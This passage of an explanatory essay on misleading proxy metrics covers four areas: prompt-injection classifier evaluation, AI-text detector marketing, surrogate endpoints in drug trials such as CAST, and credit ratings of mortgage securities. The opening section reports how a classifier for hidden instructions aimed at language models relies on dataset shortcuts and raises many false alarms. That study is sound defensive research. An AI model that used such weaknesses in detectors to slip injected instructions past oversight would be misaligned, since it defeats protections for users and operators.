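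AUROC doesn't show how many prompts a classifier gets wrong, so Fomin also compared accuracy on six datasets that came with their own test sets. The Llama-based classifier was between 1.2 and 25.4 points more accurate when its training data included other prompts from the same dataset. One of the six datasets consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron, so every error on it is a false alarm. The false alarm rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. The two rates come from different samples of emails, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

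When hidden instructions are rare, most of the classifier's flags will be false alarms. Across the harmless datasets, the classifier flagged 6.8% of prompts at its default threshold when it had not seen the dataset before. It caught about two thirds of the hidden instructions. If a company processes 100,000 prompts and 100 of them contain hidden instructions, the classifier will catch about 67 and raise about 6,800 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags will be correct.

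### Why the standard remedies failed

Part of the problem may be how the benchmark was built. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, 11 contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier can label prompts from these 11 correctly by recognizing which dataset they come from, without learning what makes a prompt malicious. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations, and it was right 89% of the time.

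Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, most of which aim to make a classifier depend less on the dataset. One trains the classifier against a second model that predicts the dataset from the features the classifier uses. Another deletes the parts of the activations that best identify the dataset. Three give some prompts more weight than others, and one balances malicious and harmless examples. The last, tested on Gemma, switches off 22 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts. The overall results on unseen datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

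The largest loss came from deleting the parts of the activations that identify the dataset, and it suggests why the remedies failed. Deleting an equal number of random directions caused a loss of only 0.02 points, so the targeted deletion must have removed something the classifier needed. Some information apparently helps identify both the dataset and the malicious prompts. The layout of an email, for instance, could show which collection a prompt came from and also be a real clue if attackers often use email. After the targeted deletion, accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another.

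Fomin says this evidence is consistent with an overlap but doesn't prove that the overlap causes the problem. On five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, the average gap was still 12.5 points, so the one-sided datasets can't fully explain it. Deleting 14 suspected shortcuts from a classifier built on Llama changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin also did not try every setting of the remedies, so some might work better with more tuning.

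Leave-one-dataset-out testing gives a more realistic estimate than cross-validation, but it still depends on which datasets the researcher collected. If those datasets resemble one another more than they resemble a customer's prompts, the estimate will be too high. The test also leaves out attackers who adapt to the classifier. Fomin warns that a small gap between the two kinds of test "should not be read as a deployment safety guarantee".

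The Norwegian students had effectively run a test of this kind when they trained their model on research abstracts and tried it on other text. The model's result on the other text was a useful warning about how it would do on marketing copy, but Workado advertised its result on abstracts.

### Buyers who want one number

Sellers can reply that buyers ask for a single headline number. A school comparing five detectors is unlikely to read five test reports, and an honest seller who advertises 75% may lose customers to a rival who advertises 98%. Mufarrige made a similar point, saying that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach consumers. The order against Workado does little to ease this pressure on other sellers because it binds only one company.

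But wanting to advertise a single number doesn't explain why Workado chose its detector's accuracy on research abstracts. "75% accurate on general text" is only slightly longer than "98% accurate" and would be much more useful to a marketer. A school would still need a separate figure for false accusations, because overall accuracy combines false accusations with AI-written text that the detector misses.

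The school can estimate that figure itself. Essays handed in before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are almost certainly human-written, so any flag on them is almost certainly a mistake. If a detector flags 6 of 300 such essays drawn at random, the school can be 95% confident that the detector wrongly flags no more than about 4% of similar essays. A 4% rate could still mean 38 false accusations among the 950 honest students in the earlier example.

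## Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

Someone testing a heart drug may have to follow thousands of patients for years before enough have died to show whether the drug saves lives. Drug developers therefore often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, the size of a tumour on a scan or the amount of virus in the blood. A measure used in place of how patients feel, function or survive is called a *surrogate endpoint*, and it is medicine's version of a proxy metric.

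Surrogate endpoints can make trials much smaller. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. Detecting an effect on deaths or symptoms could have taken more than 50,000 men, and using biopsy results instead cut that number to a third. Surrogates are also common. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as the main outcome, depending on the disease and how a surrogate is defined.

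### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients often don't notice them, but those who have them are almost four times as likely to die of heart problems, and many of those deaths are sudden. Cardiologists reasoned that an extra beat could set off a fatal rhythm, so a drug that removed these beats should prevent deaths.

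Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, removed extra heartbeats very well. The FDA, the US drug regulator, had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythm problems and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also gave them to patients whose extra beats seemed harmless. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two by April 1989. Nobody had yet shown that the drugs helped people live longer.

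The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) set out to test this. After a pilot study of about 500 patients, it began enrolling people in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the trial worked like this:

1. Researchers recorded the heartbeats of heart attack survivors for at least 18 hours. They admitted patients with six or more extra beats an hour whose main pumping chamber pushed out no more than 55% of its blood with each beat, or 40% if the heart attack was at least 90 days in the past.
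2. Each patient openly tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to see whether it cut the extra beats by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%.
3. The researchers randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to take either that drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the second step and 1,727 of them had reached the third, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989). Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate. If suppressing extra beats prevented deaths, these patients should have benefited.

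Instead, more of them died. The table shows the combined results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. The final count comes from Journal Watch (1991).

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, 1991 final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

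The final count amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients who took one of the drugs. In the 1989 report, the death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times the rate on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. NHLBI stopped both drugs in April 1989 and continued with moricizine in a second trial, which it also stopped early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

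Doctors would have found it hard to notice the harm in their own patients. Fainting, new heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were about equally common on drug and placebo. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were also already healthier before treatment. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as heart function, these patients had a 34% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who saw patients do better when they responded to treatment could easily have credited the drug.

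The trial's result also applies only to certain patients. The *Preliminary report* says it is unknown whether the findings hold for others who might take such drugs. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors have since extended the findings to heart conditions that CAST never studied.

### How a good marker can mislead

Fleming and DeMets sum up the problem as "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and describe several ways it can arise. The marker may accompany the disease without contributing to deaths, so changing it doesn't help patients. The disease may kill in several ways, only one of which involves the marker. A drug may also work in a way that doesn't affect the marker, so its benefit is underestimated.

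A fourth possibility, which they consider the most important, is that the drug does harm unrelated to the disease process. Encainide and flecainide already carried warnings that they could worsen heart rhythms in some patients, although CAST did not establish how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

Cholesterol treatments show how such harm can cancel out a real benefit. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials in which diets, hormones and various drugs lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. Anyone who looked only at cholesterol, or even at coronary deaths, would have thought the treatments were saving lives.

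### Prentice's criteria

In the year CAST stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. For Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a marker is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He turned this into two main conditions:

- The marker predicts the outcome.
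- Once the patient's marker history is known, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction.

The second condition can be written as

death rate (given marker and treatment) = death rate (given marker alone)

and it must hold throughout the trial. It means that the whole effect of the treatment on survival shows up in the marker.

Here is an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group, in which the marker is whether a patient's extra beats have disappeared:

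| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without extra beats | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 4 (2%) | 48 (6%) |
| Patients with extra beats | 800 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| All deaths | 44 (4.4%) | 68 (6.8%) |

The first condition holds, because in both groups patients without extra beats are less likely to die. The drug also greatly improves the marker, with extra beats disappearing in 80% of patients, compared with 20% on placebo. But the second condition fails. Among patients without extra beats, 2% die on placebo and 6% die on the drug, so the risk of death still depends on the treatment once the marker is known. Applying the placebo group's death rates to the drug group's markers gives a prediction of 16 + 10 = 26 deaths on the drug, but the actual number is 68.

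*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a marker can mislead about a drug's effect even if it predicts the outcome perfectly within each treatment group. Suppose a patient's risk equals the marker on placebo and twice the marker on the drug. If the drug lowers the average marker from 10 to 7, it raises the average risk from 10 to 14.

The same paper points to the finasteride trial as a real case in which the lines for drug and placebo may differ. Fewer men developed prostate cancer on finasteride, but a larger share of the cancers were of the more dangerous, high-grade kind. The biopsy count alone could not show whether deaths would rise or fall. (Later follow-up found almost the same survival in both groups.)

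Checking Prentice's second condition requires data on who died under each treatment, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. The result also applies only to the treatments compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in one of cholesterol drugs. Smoking habits might be a suitable surrogate for judging a campaign against smoking, but are clearly useless for judging a pill meant to prevent lung cancer. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would meet his definition.

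Even a marker that meets the conditions in one trial may not explain the drug's effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that something unmeasured, such as general frailty, can influence both the marker and survival. Comparing patients who happen to have the same marker value is then different from setting the marker to that value in an experiment.

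### Correlation across patients and across trials

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) extended the problem from one trial to many, which lets researchers measure two correlations. The patient-level correlation shows whether patients with better marker values have better outcomes. The trial-level correlation shows whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more.

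In the trial-level correlation, each randomised trial is one point, which plots the treatment's effect on the marker against its effect on the outcome. The invented trial above has a clear patient-level association in both groups, but its point combines a large improvement in the marker with 2.4 more deaths per 100 patients.

Only the trial-level correlation helps predict what a new treatment will do. A patient's marker may be good because the patient is healthy, but a difference in markers between two randomly assigned groups comes from the treatment or from chance. Weir and Taylor (2022) report in *Informed decision‐making* that guidance for NICE, the agency that advises on which treatments England's health service should fund, also describes patient-level association as insufficient by itself.

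Suppose that across 20 trials of similar blood pressure drugs, each 10-point fall in blood pressure goes with two fewer deaths per 100 patients. If a new drug of the same kind lowers blood pressure by 15 points, the forecast is three fewer deaths per 100. If such forecasts can be wrong by two deaths either way, the drug has to lower blood pressure by more than 10 points before anyone can expect it to save lives. Weir and Taylor call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. It is useful to regulators because they can require the next drug to exceed it.

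The method needs many trials that recorded both the marker and the outcome, and there are seldom enough. Even a trial with 10,000 patients supplies only one point. A line fitted to trials of one kind of drug may also fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce deaths from heart disease. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, so a line fitted to statin trials would have predicted a benefit, but the therapy increases heart disease.

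Scores for machine-learning models need the same kind of evidence. A study that compares a score with accuracy on one source dataset and one target dataset is like a single trial, even if it reports a high rank correlation across many checkpoints of one model. To use the score at a new hospital, a developer needs to know how well it has predicted accuracy across many earlier moves from one hospital to another.

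### Approval before the outcome is known

Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before anyone has validated it this thoroughly. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

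Fleming and DeMets recount that the FDA approved the heart failure drug flosequinan because it helped some patients exercise for longer when other drugs had not helped enough or had caused side effects. As a condition of approval, the company had to complete a trial that measured deaths. In that trial, patients on flosequinan had a 43% higher risk of dying, and the manufacturer took it off the market. Patients outside the trial had been taking the drug in the meantime.

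Many accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs that shrink tumours. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), followed up 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases (43%). The FDA had converted 29 of the approvals (63%) to regular ones, so some drugs won full approval without that evidence. The other 26 drugs may still have helped patients, because some confirmatory trials were unfinished and others measured another surrogate, such as the time before the cancer grew again.

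In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. Under draft guidance from January 2025, this generally means the trial has started enrolling patients. Starting early matters because people are less willing to risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor.

Manyara and colleagues address a different weakness, the way researchers report surrogates. In their checklist, they ask researchers to be open about using a surrogate in place of the outcome patients care about, including with trial participants. They searched extensively but could not find a published trial report that described telling participants well enough to serve as an example, so they adapted one from a trial protocol.

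### The cost of waiting

Insisting on survival data can also lead to deaths. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease that kills 20% of patients each year, and a new drug would halve that rate. Over two years, 3,600 of them would die without the drug and 1,900 with it, so a two-year wait would result in 1,700 more deaths. On the other hand, if 10,000 people took a drug as harmful as the ones in CAST, about 480 more would die within ten months. How much evidence to demand therefore depends on how deadly the disease is and how far the surrogate can be trusted.

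Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is the best-known surrogate that held up. An earlier surrogate in HIV trials was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus attacks, but several trials had shown that a drug's effect on this number did not capture its effect on AIDS or death. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets were wary of viral load too, warning that it might overstate the benefit of the new protease inhibitors, which lowered it substantially but only for a short time.

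A year later, the ACTG 320 trial tested one of these drugs, indinavir, in 1,156 patients who were also taking two older drugs. Of the patients given indinavir, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those not given it. Regulators have since accepted lasting suppression of the virus as the main outcome in trials of HIV drugs. Viral load had two advantages over extra heartbeats as a surrogate: the virus causes the disease, and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying.

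Cholesterol has also turned out to be a more useful surrogate endpoint than the early trials suggested, at least for statins. In a Scandinavian trial that Fleming and DeMets describe, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Fleming and DeMets were still unwilling to judge a new drug by its effect on cholesterol alone.

Fleming and DeMets support using surrogates in early trials to decide which drugs to test in a large trial that measures survival. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* advises against drawing conclusions even at that stage if the only evidence for a marker is a high correlation with the outcome. A misleading marker may lead a company to abandon a drug that would have saved lives, and no later trial will reveal the mistake.

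## AAA ratings of mortgage securities

Someone who lends money for ten years may wait ten years to learn whether the borrower will repay all of it. A credit rating stands in for that outcome in the meantime, much as a surrogate endpoint does in a drug trial. The three main rating agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Their grades run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to C, and anything from BBB- up counts as investment grade. (Moody's writes Aaa.)

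*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) notes that the agencies stress that a rating only ranks securities by their long-run prospects. But readers can also estimate a default rate for each rating from its track record. In the historical figures that Fitch used, about 0.02% of AAA corporate bonds defaulted each year, or 0.2% over ten years. For BBB- bonds, the yearly rate was 0.75%.

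### Turning risky loans into AAA securities

To create a mortgage security, a bank pools many home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses nothing until losses have used up all the tranches below it.

Suppose a pool has 100 loans of $1 each. Every loan has a 10% chance of default, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The lower slice absorbs the first 20 losses, so the top slice, worth $80, loses money only if more than 20 loans default. How likely that is depends on whether the loans fail separately or together:

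| How defaults happen | Chance that the top slice loses money |
|---|---|
| Each loan fails or survives independently | 0.08% |
| House prices have a one-in-ten chance of falling. If they fall, each loan's risk is 28%; if not, it is 8% | about 9.5% |
| All the loans fail together or none do | 10% |

Each loan's overall risk of default is 10% in every row, so an analyst who knows only that figure can't tell which row applies. The analyst also needs data on how defaults cluster, preferably from a period when house prices fell.

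Most of the pool's value is in the top slice, so a bank that could get that slice rated AAA could sell most of a risky pool as a safe investment. Coval and colleagues cite a Fitch estimate that about 60% of such products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

The middle slices were harder to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, banks solved this by buying the BBB and A slices of many mortgage securities, pooling them and dividing the pool into new slices. These new securities were a type of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and rating agencies rated many of their slices AAA.

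Pooling and slicing mortgages twice greatly magnifies small errors in their estimated default risk. *Find the Mistake* (Waldmann, 2010) quotes an example with 100 mortgages that default independently, each with a 5% chance. A slice that fails if ten or more default has a 2.8% chance of failing. If a bank pools 100 such slices from separate pools and slices them in the same way, the equivalent slice of the new pool has about a 0.05% chance of failing. But if each mortgage actually has a 6% chance of defaulting, the first slice's chance of failing rises to 7.8% and the second's to about 25%.

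Coval and colleagues found a similar effect in a more realistic simulation, where defaults within each pool were correlated. When they raised the loans' default risk from 5% to 10%, the top slice of an ordinary pool lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff, though its rating fell from AAA to A+. A middle slice of the second-stage CDO, also rated AAA at first, lost half its expected payoff.

### Data from a period of rising prices

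Lending to subprime borrowers, those with weak credit records, had a short history. It grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while the average borrower's credit quality declined. Many pools also held loans from the same regions and years, which made them more likely to fail together.

In his Senate testimony (*Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*), the head of Moody's parent company compared the 2006 loans with similar subprime loans in the downturn of 2000 and 2001. But house prices rose 89% between 2000 and 2006, so that downturn gave the agencies no examples of how subprime loans would perform when prices fell across the country. According to Coval and colleagues, an investment firm learned in March 2007 that Fitch's model assumed house prices would keep rising.

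*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary report by the inquiry commission's staff, says that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. In his *Opening Remarks* at a hearing, the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides (2010), said that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day. He also said that only four American companies had that rating at the time of the hearing. The mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 were worth $869 billion, he said, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

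Of 30 AAA slices of CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 fell to "junk", meaning below investment grade. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of structured securities, a category that includes mortgage securities and CDOs. Nearly a third of these had been AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009).

### How the letters gained legal force

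Banks wanted mortgage slices rated on the same scale as company bonds because many investors could buy only securities with a certain rating. Coval and colleagues say these ratings created an "illusion of comparability".

Moody's encouraged comparison between its ratings of companies and of structured securities. In March 2007 it wrote that it intended a given rating to mean the same expected loss over a given period for everything on its global scale, which covered both. Its 2004 definitions had called ratings "opinions of the relative credit risk", which implies only an ordering. Both statements appear in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which Moody's accepted in a settlement. Moody's also had a table of target losses for each grade, developed in 1989.

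*Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report* (Calculated Risk, 2011) reproduces the inquiry commission's conclusions that some investors had to use ratings and that some regulations based banks' required capital on them. A rating could therefore determine whether a fund was allowed to buy a security, or how much capital a bank had to hold against losses on it.

Bank managers treated AAA ratings as a reason not to examine the securities further. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

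### Why calling ratings opinions did little

The agencies said throughout that their ratings were opinions. In 2010 McDaniel repeated that investors should treat a rating as a tool, "not a buy, sell or hold recommendation" (HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*). This was accurate but gave investors little to act on, because it left out how far a rating might be off and that a mortgage slice's rating, unlike a single company's, depended heavily on an assumption about defaults happening together.

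An investor who took the warning seriously would have had to examine the loans. But rated mortgage securities were attractive, The New York Times wrote in 2008, because people who knew nothing about the underlying loans could buy them. Warren Buffett, whose company was Moody's largest shareholder, said he never relied on ratings because he made his own judgments. A pension fund with a small staff could hardly judge thousands of mortgages for itself.

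The disclaimer also had no effect on rules that used the ratings. If a rule lets a bank hold less capital against AAA securities, the bank can do so whether the agency calls AAA an opinion or a fact. A bank that ignored the rating and held extra capital would have earned less than its competitors while house prices kept rising.

### Small losses on downgraded securities

A downgrade is a revised forecast, and many of the downgraded securities still paid nearly everything they owed. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that privately issued AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by 2013. They call the misrating of these securities "modest" and dispute that bad ratings were a major factor in the crisis. A passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) puts the average loss on subprime AAA securities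 at 0.42%.

These findings are compatible with mass downgrades. If 22 of the 100 loans in the example default, the top slice fails to pay in full, but its owners lose only $2 of their $80, or 2.5%.

The ratings were also of some use for ranking securities by risk. AAA securities lost 2.3% on average, while losses across the whole market were about 6.5% of its value before the crisis, according to the NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. The ratings were much less reliable as a measure of how large the risk was. Based on Fitch's figures, 0.2% of AAA company bonds would be expected to default in ten years. The 2.3% average loss is more than ten times that rate, and the gap in losses is larger still because a default rarely wipes out a bond's whole value. Ospina and Uhlig's averages also cover many years of lending and leave out the CDOs, where rating errors did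 the most damage.

Even a correct average doesn't show when losses will come. Suppose a bank owns 100 bonds, each with a 1% chance of failing because of a fire at the borrower's factory. The bank should expect to lose about one. If each bond instead has a 1% chance of failing because of a deep recession, the bank will probably lose none, but it could lose all 100 at once, just when its other investments are doing badly. A rating based on expected loss can be the same in both cases. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007) liken many structured securities to the second kind, call them "economic catastrophe bonds", and find that investors received far too little extra interest for the risk.

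### The agencies' defence and the role of fees

McDaniel's defence was that the 2006 securities had enough protection to withstand a repeat of the earlier downturn, and that the actual decline was unprecedented. He and Buffett both said that almost nobody had foreseen it. Angelides replied that there had been warnings, including a 2006 report from Moody's own economic research business, and that house prices had fallen only about 4% when the mass downgrades began in July 2007. McDaniel may be right that most people made the same mistake, but a forecast that works only if the future resembles a mild recession is a weak basis for an AAA rating, which is supposed to hold up in bad times.

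Other critics put most of the blame on fees. The bank that sold a security also paid for its rating and could go to another agency if it didn't like the result. The three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. The chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations said the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis and "did it for the money".

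Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team that rated subprime CDOs, told the inquiry commission that he managed to turn down just one questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Kolchinsky also said his manager complained that he spent too much time reading research.

In the Justice Department's account, competition affected the rating standard itself in at least one case. In March 2004 an internal Moody's memo warned that the company might be unable to compete for one type of CDO with its existing Aaa standard. The next month a committee approved an easier target, between the published targets for Aaa and the grade below, and decided not to announce it. The committee also argued that the old target was far stricter than the default history of Aaa corporate bonds required.

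That change was too small to explain the collapse. Moody's estimated its effect at about half a notch when reversing it in the company's CDO software in 2010, whereas a fall from AAA to junk is at least ten notches. The pressure to win business probably did more harm by discouraging analysts from questioning their assumptions. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that an initial check showed some mortgage ratings were "4 notches off". Since 2001 Moody's had rated mortgage slices below Aaa without calculating their expected loss, although it told the public that its ratings measured expected loss.

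Fees and misreading also reinforced each other, because a bank would pay for an AAA rating only if investors and regulators would treat it as proof of safety. An agency paid by investors would have had less reason to please the banks, but it would still have had to rate subprime loans without data from a nationwide fall in house prices.

### Changing the rules and the letters

In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission needed six sets of rule changes to comply. It finished five between 2011 and 2015, including one for money market funds, and the last in June 2023, according to its *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*.

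The last change was to a rule against manipulating prices while a security is being sold to the public. SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) explains that the rule now relies on credit risk models instead of ratings. But a model's estimate, like a rating, is a forecast based on past data and could fail in the same way. Section 939A also doesn't stop a private fund from requiring AAA ratings in its own investment policy. The changes took 13 years and coincided with many other financial reforms, so their effect on how much investors rely on ratings is hard to isolate.

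Dodd-Frank also made agencies more liable for their ratings. That rule took effect in July 2010, but regulators soon suspended it, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

A simpler remedy was to add a marker to the letter ratings. The SEC proposed a special label for structured ratings but put off a decision in December 2009. By February 2010, S&P and Fitch were adopting such markers worldwide as European regulation took effect, the law firm Mayer Brown (2010) reports. Moody's now adds "(sf)", for structured finance. Moody's (2016) says the marker "should eliminate any presumption" that structured and ordinary ratings with the same letter will behave alike, which is nearly the opposite of what it said in 2007.

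Coval and colleagues thought a suffix like the one in "Aaa (sf)" was best regarded as a warning label. But a buyer who notices the suffix can't learn from it how the security's risk differs from that of an Aaa company bond, and a fund whose policy allows anything rated Aaa may still be free to buy the security.

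## How wording and presentation change the way a score is read

Rating agencies told investors that ratings were opinions and later added a suffix to some ratings, but neither step made clear how far off a rating might be. Developers who publish a score for a machine-learning model face the same problem. They can change the wording around the score, the warnings attached to it and the other numbers beside it. How much this helps depends partly on the readers, some of whom are already cautious about scores.

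### What practitioners do with benchmark scores

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, eight on research and three on policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but few took a score as proof that a model was good enough for a particular job.

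Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones did. A low score could send engineers looking for a mistake or even end a project, while a high score rarely settled whether to release a model. A software developer said he had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. But a scientist who builds safety benchmarks said he gets "very nervous" when people use a score to argue that a model is ready to launch, so some people evidently do.

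Researchers were more willing to treat a higher score as a success in itself. One said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy jobs needed to know how well a model would work in practice, and many built their own tests or had people try the model. They were happier with public benchmarks in speech recognition, where the usual measure, word error rate, is close to what users care about.

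These habits match the distinction that Koyejo, a co-author of the study, draws between a compass and a certificate. The interviews show how specialists reason, but 19 people recruited through professional networks and social media can't show how common each view is. Most of them build or study AI for a living, and a hospital manager might read the same score differently.

Regulators also read benchmark scores. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in judging the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, and in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Both uses depend on the level of a score, which most of Hardy's participants did not trust. After reviewing about 110 studies, Eriksson and colleagues warn against "disproportionate trust" in benchmarks. They chose studies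 that criticise benchmarks, so their review catalogues problems well but can't show how many benchmarks have them.

### Stated accuracy and trust

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how laypeople respond to an accuracy figure. In large randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates and could change their answers to match a model's. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust in it.

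Users can therefore learn from experience that a figure is misleading, but only if they find out which answers were right. The rural clinic's staff may never learn which X-rays their model misread, and would then have only the brochure's figure to judge it by.

An accuracy figure can make people trust a model more even when it shows that the model is useless. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to spot deceptive texts with a machine's help. They generally trusted the machine less when its stated accuracy was lower, but they trusted it more when they read that it was 50% accurate, no better than chance, than when they saw no accuracy figure. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency, such as 5 right answers out of 10.

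A later experiment on deceptive texts, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. This suggests that the earlier result may depend on the details of the task, though the guidelines and statement could still have had an effect that the experiment didn't detect.

Readers can also understand a figure and still use it badly. In a study by He and Buijsman, people predicted loan outcomes with help from a system whose accuracy was explained through familiar analogies. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but participants still tended to rely on the system too little, possibly because they overestimated their own ability.

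Scores can affect people's opinion of a language model even after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 Americans work with one of six models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms. Each participant first saw a page with a model's name, its release year and simple scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from a public leaderboard. A third of the participants saw the correct page, a third saw a better model's page, and a third saw a worse model's page.

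Before they started, participants who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. The quality of a participant's work did not predict how their opinion changed. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, but the description had no detectable effect on it. Because the page showed well-known names such as GPT-5 next to the scores, the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the names.

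The description may also have influenced how readily people accepted the model's suggestions. On the acronym task, participants who expected a better model submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as those who expected a worse one. Some of this difference could come from the models, since the weakest were never undersold and the strongest never oversold. Accepting more suggestions did not measurably worsen the acronyms. But Morabito and colleagues point out that when someone has to decide whether to take a system's advice, trust directly affects whether the final answer is right. A doctor reviewing an X-ray model's finding makes that kind of decision.

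None of these experiments used a source-only score. Participants mostly saw accuracy percentages or simple ratings, whereas a developer who reads about TopoGeoScore sees a rank correlation of -0.945. Some readers may take that to mean about 94.5% accuracy, as a pharmacy magazine mistook the Epic model's AUROC for the share of sepsis cases it caught. How often this happens is unknown.

### Confidence, warnings and labels

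An accuracy figure describes a model's average performance, but a user must decide one case at a time. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI system that showed its confidence in each recommendation. When that confidence was well calibrated, meaning it matched how often the system was right, participants' accuracy improved by 20% (95% interval 18 to 23). This large benefit depends on calibration, which distribution shift can destroy, as it did in the blood-cell study.

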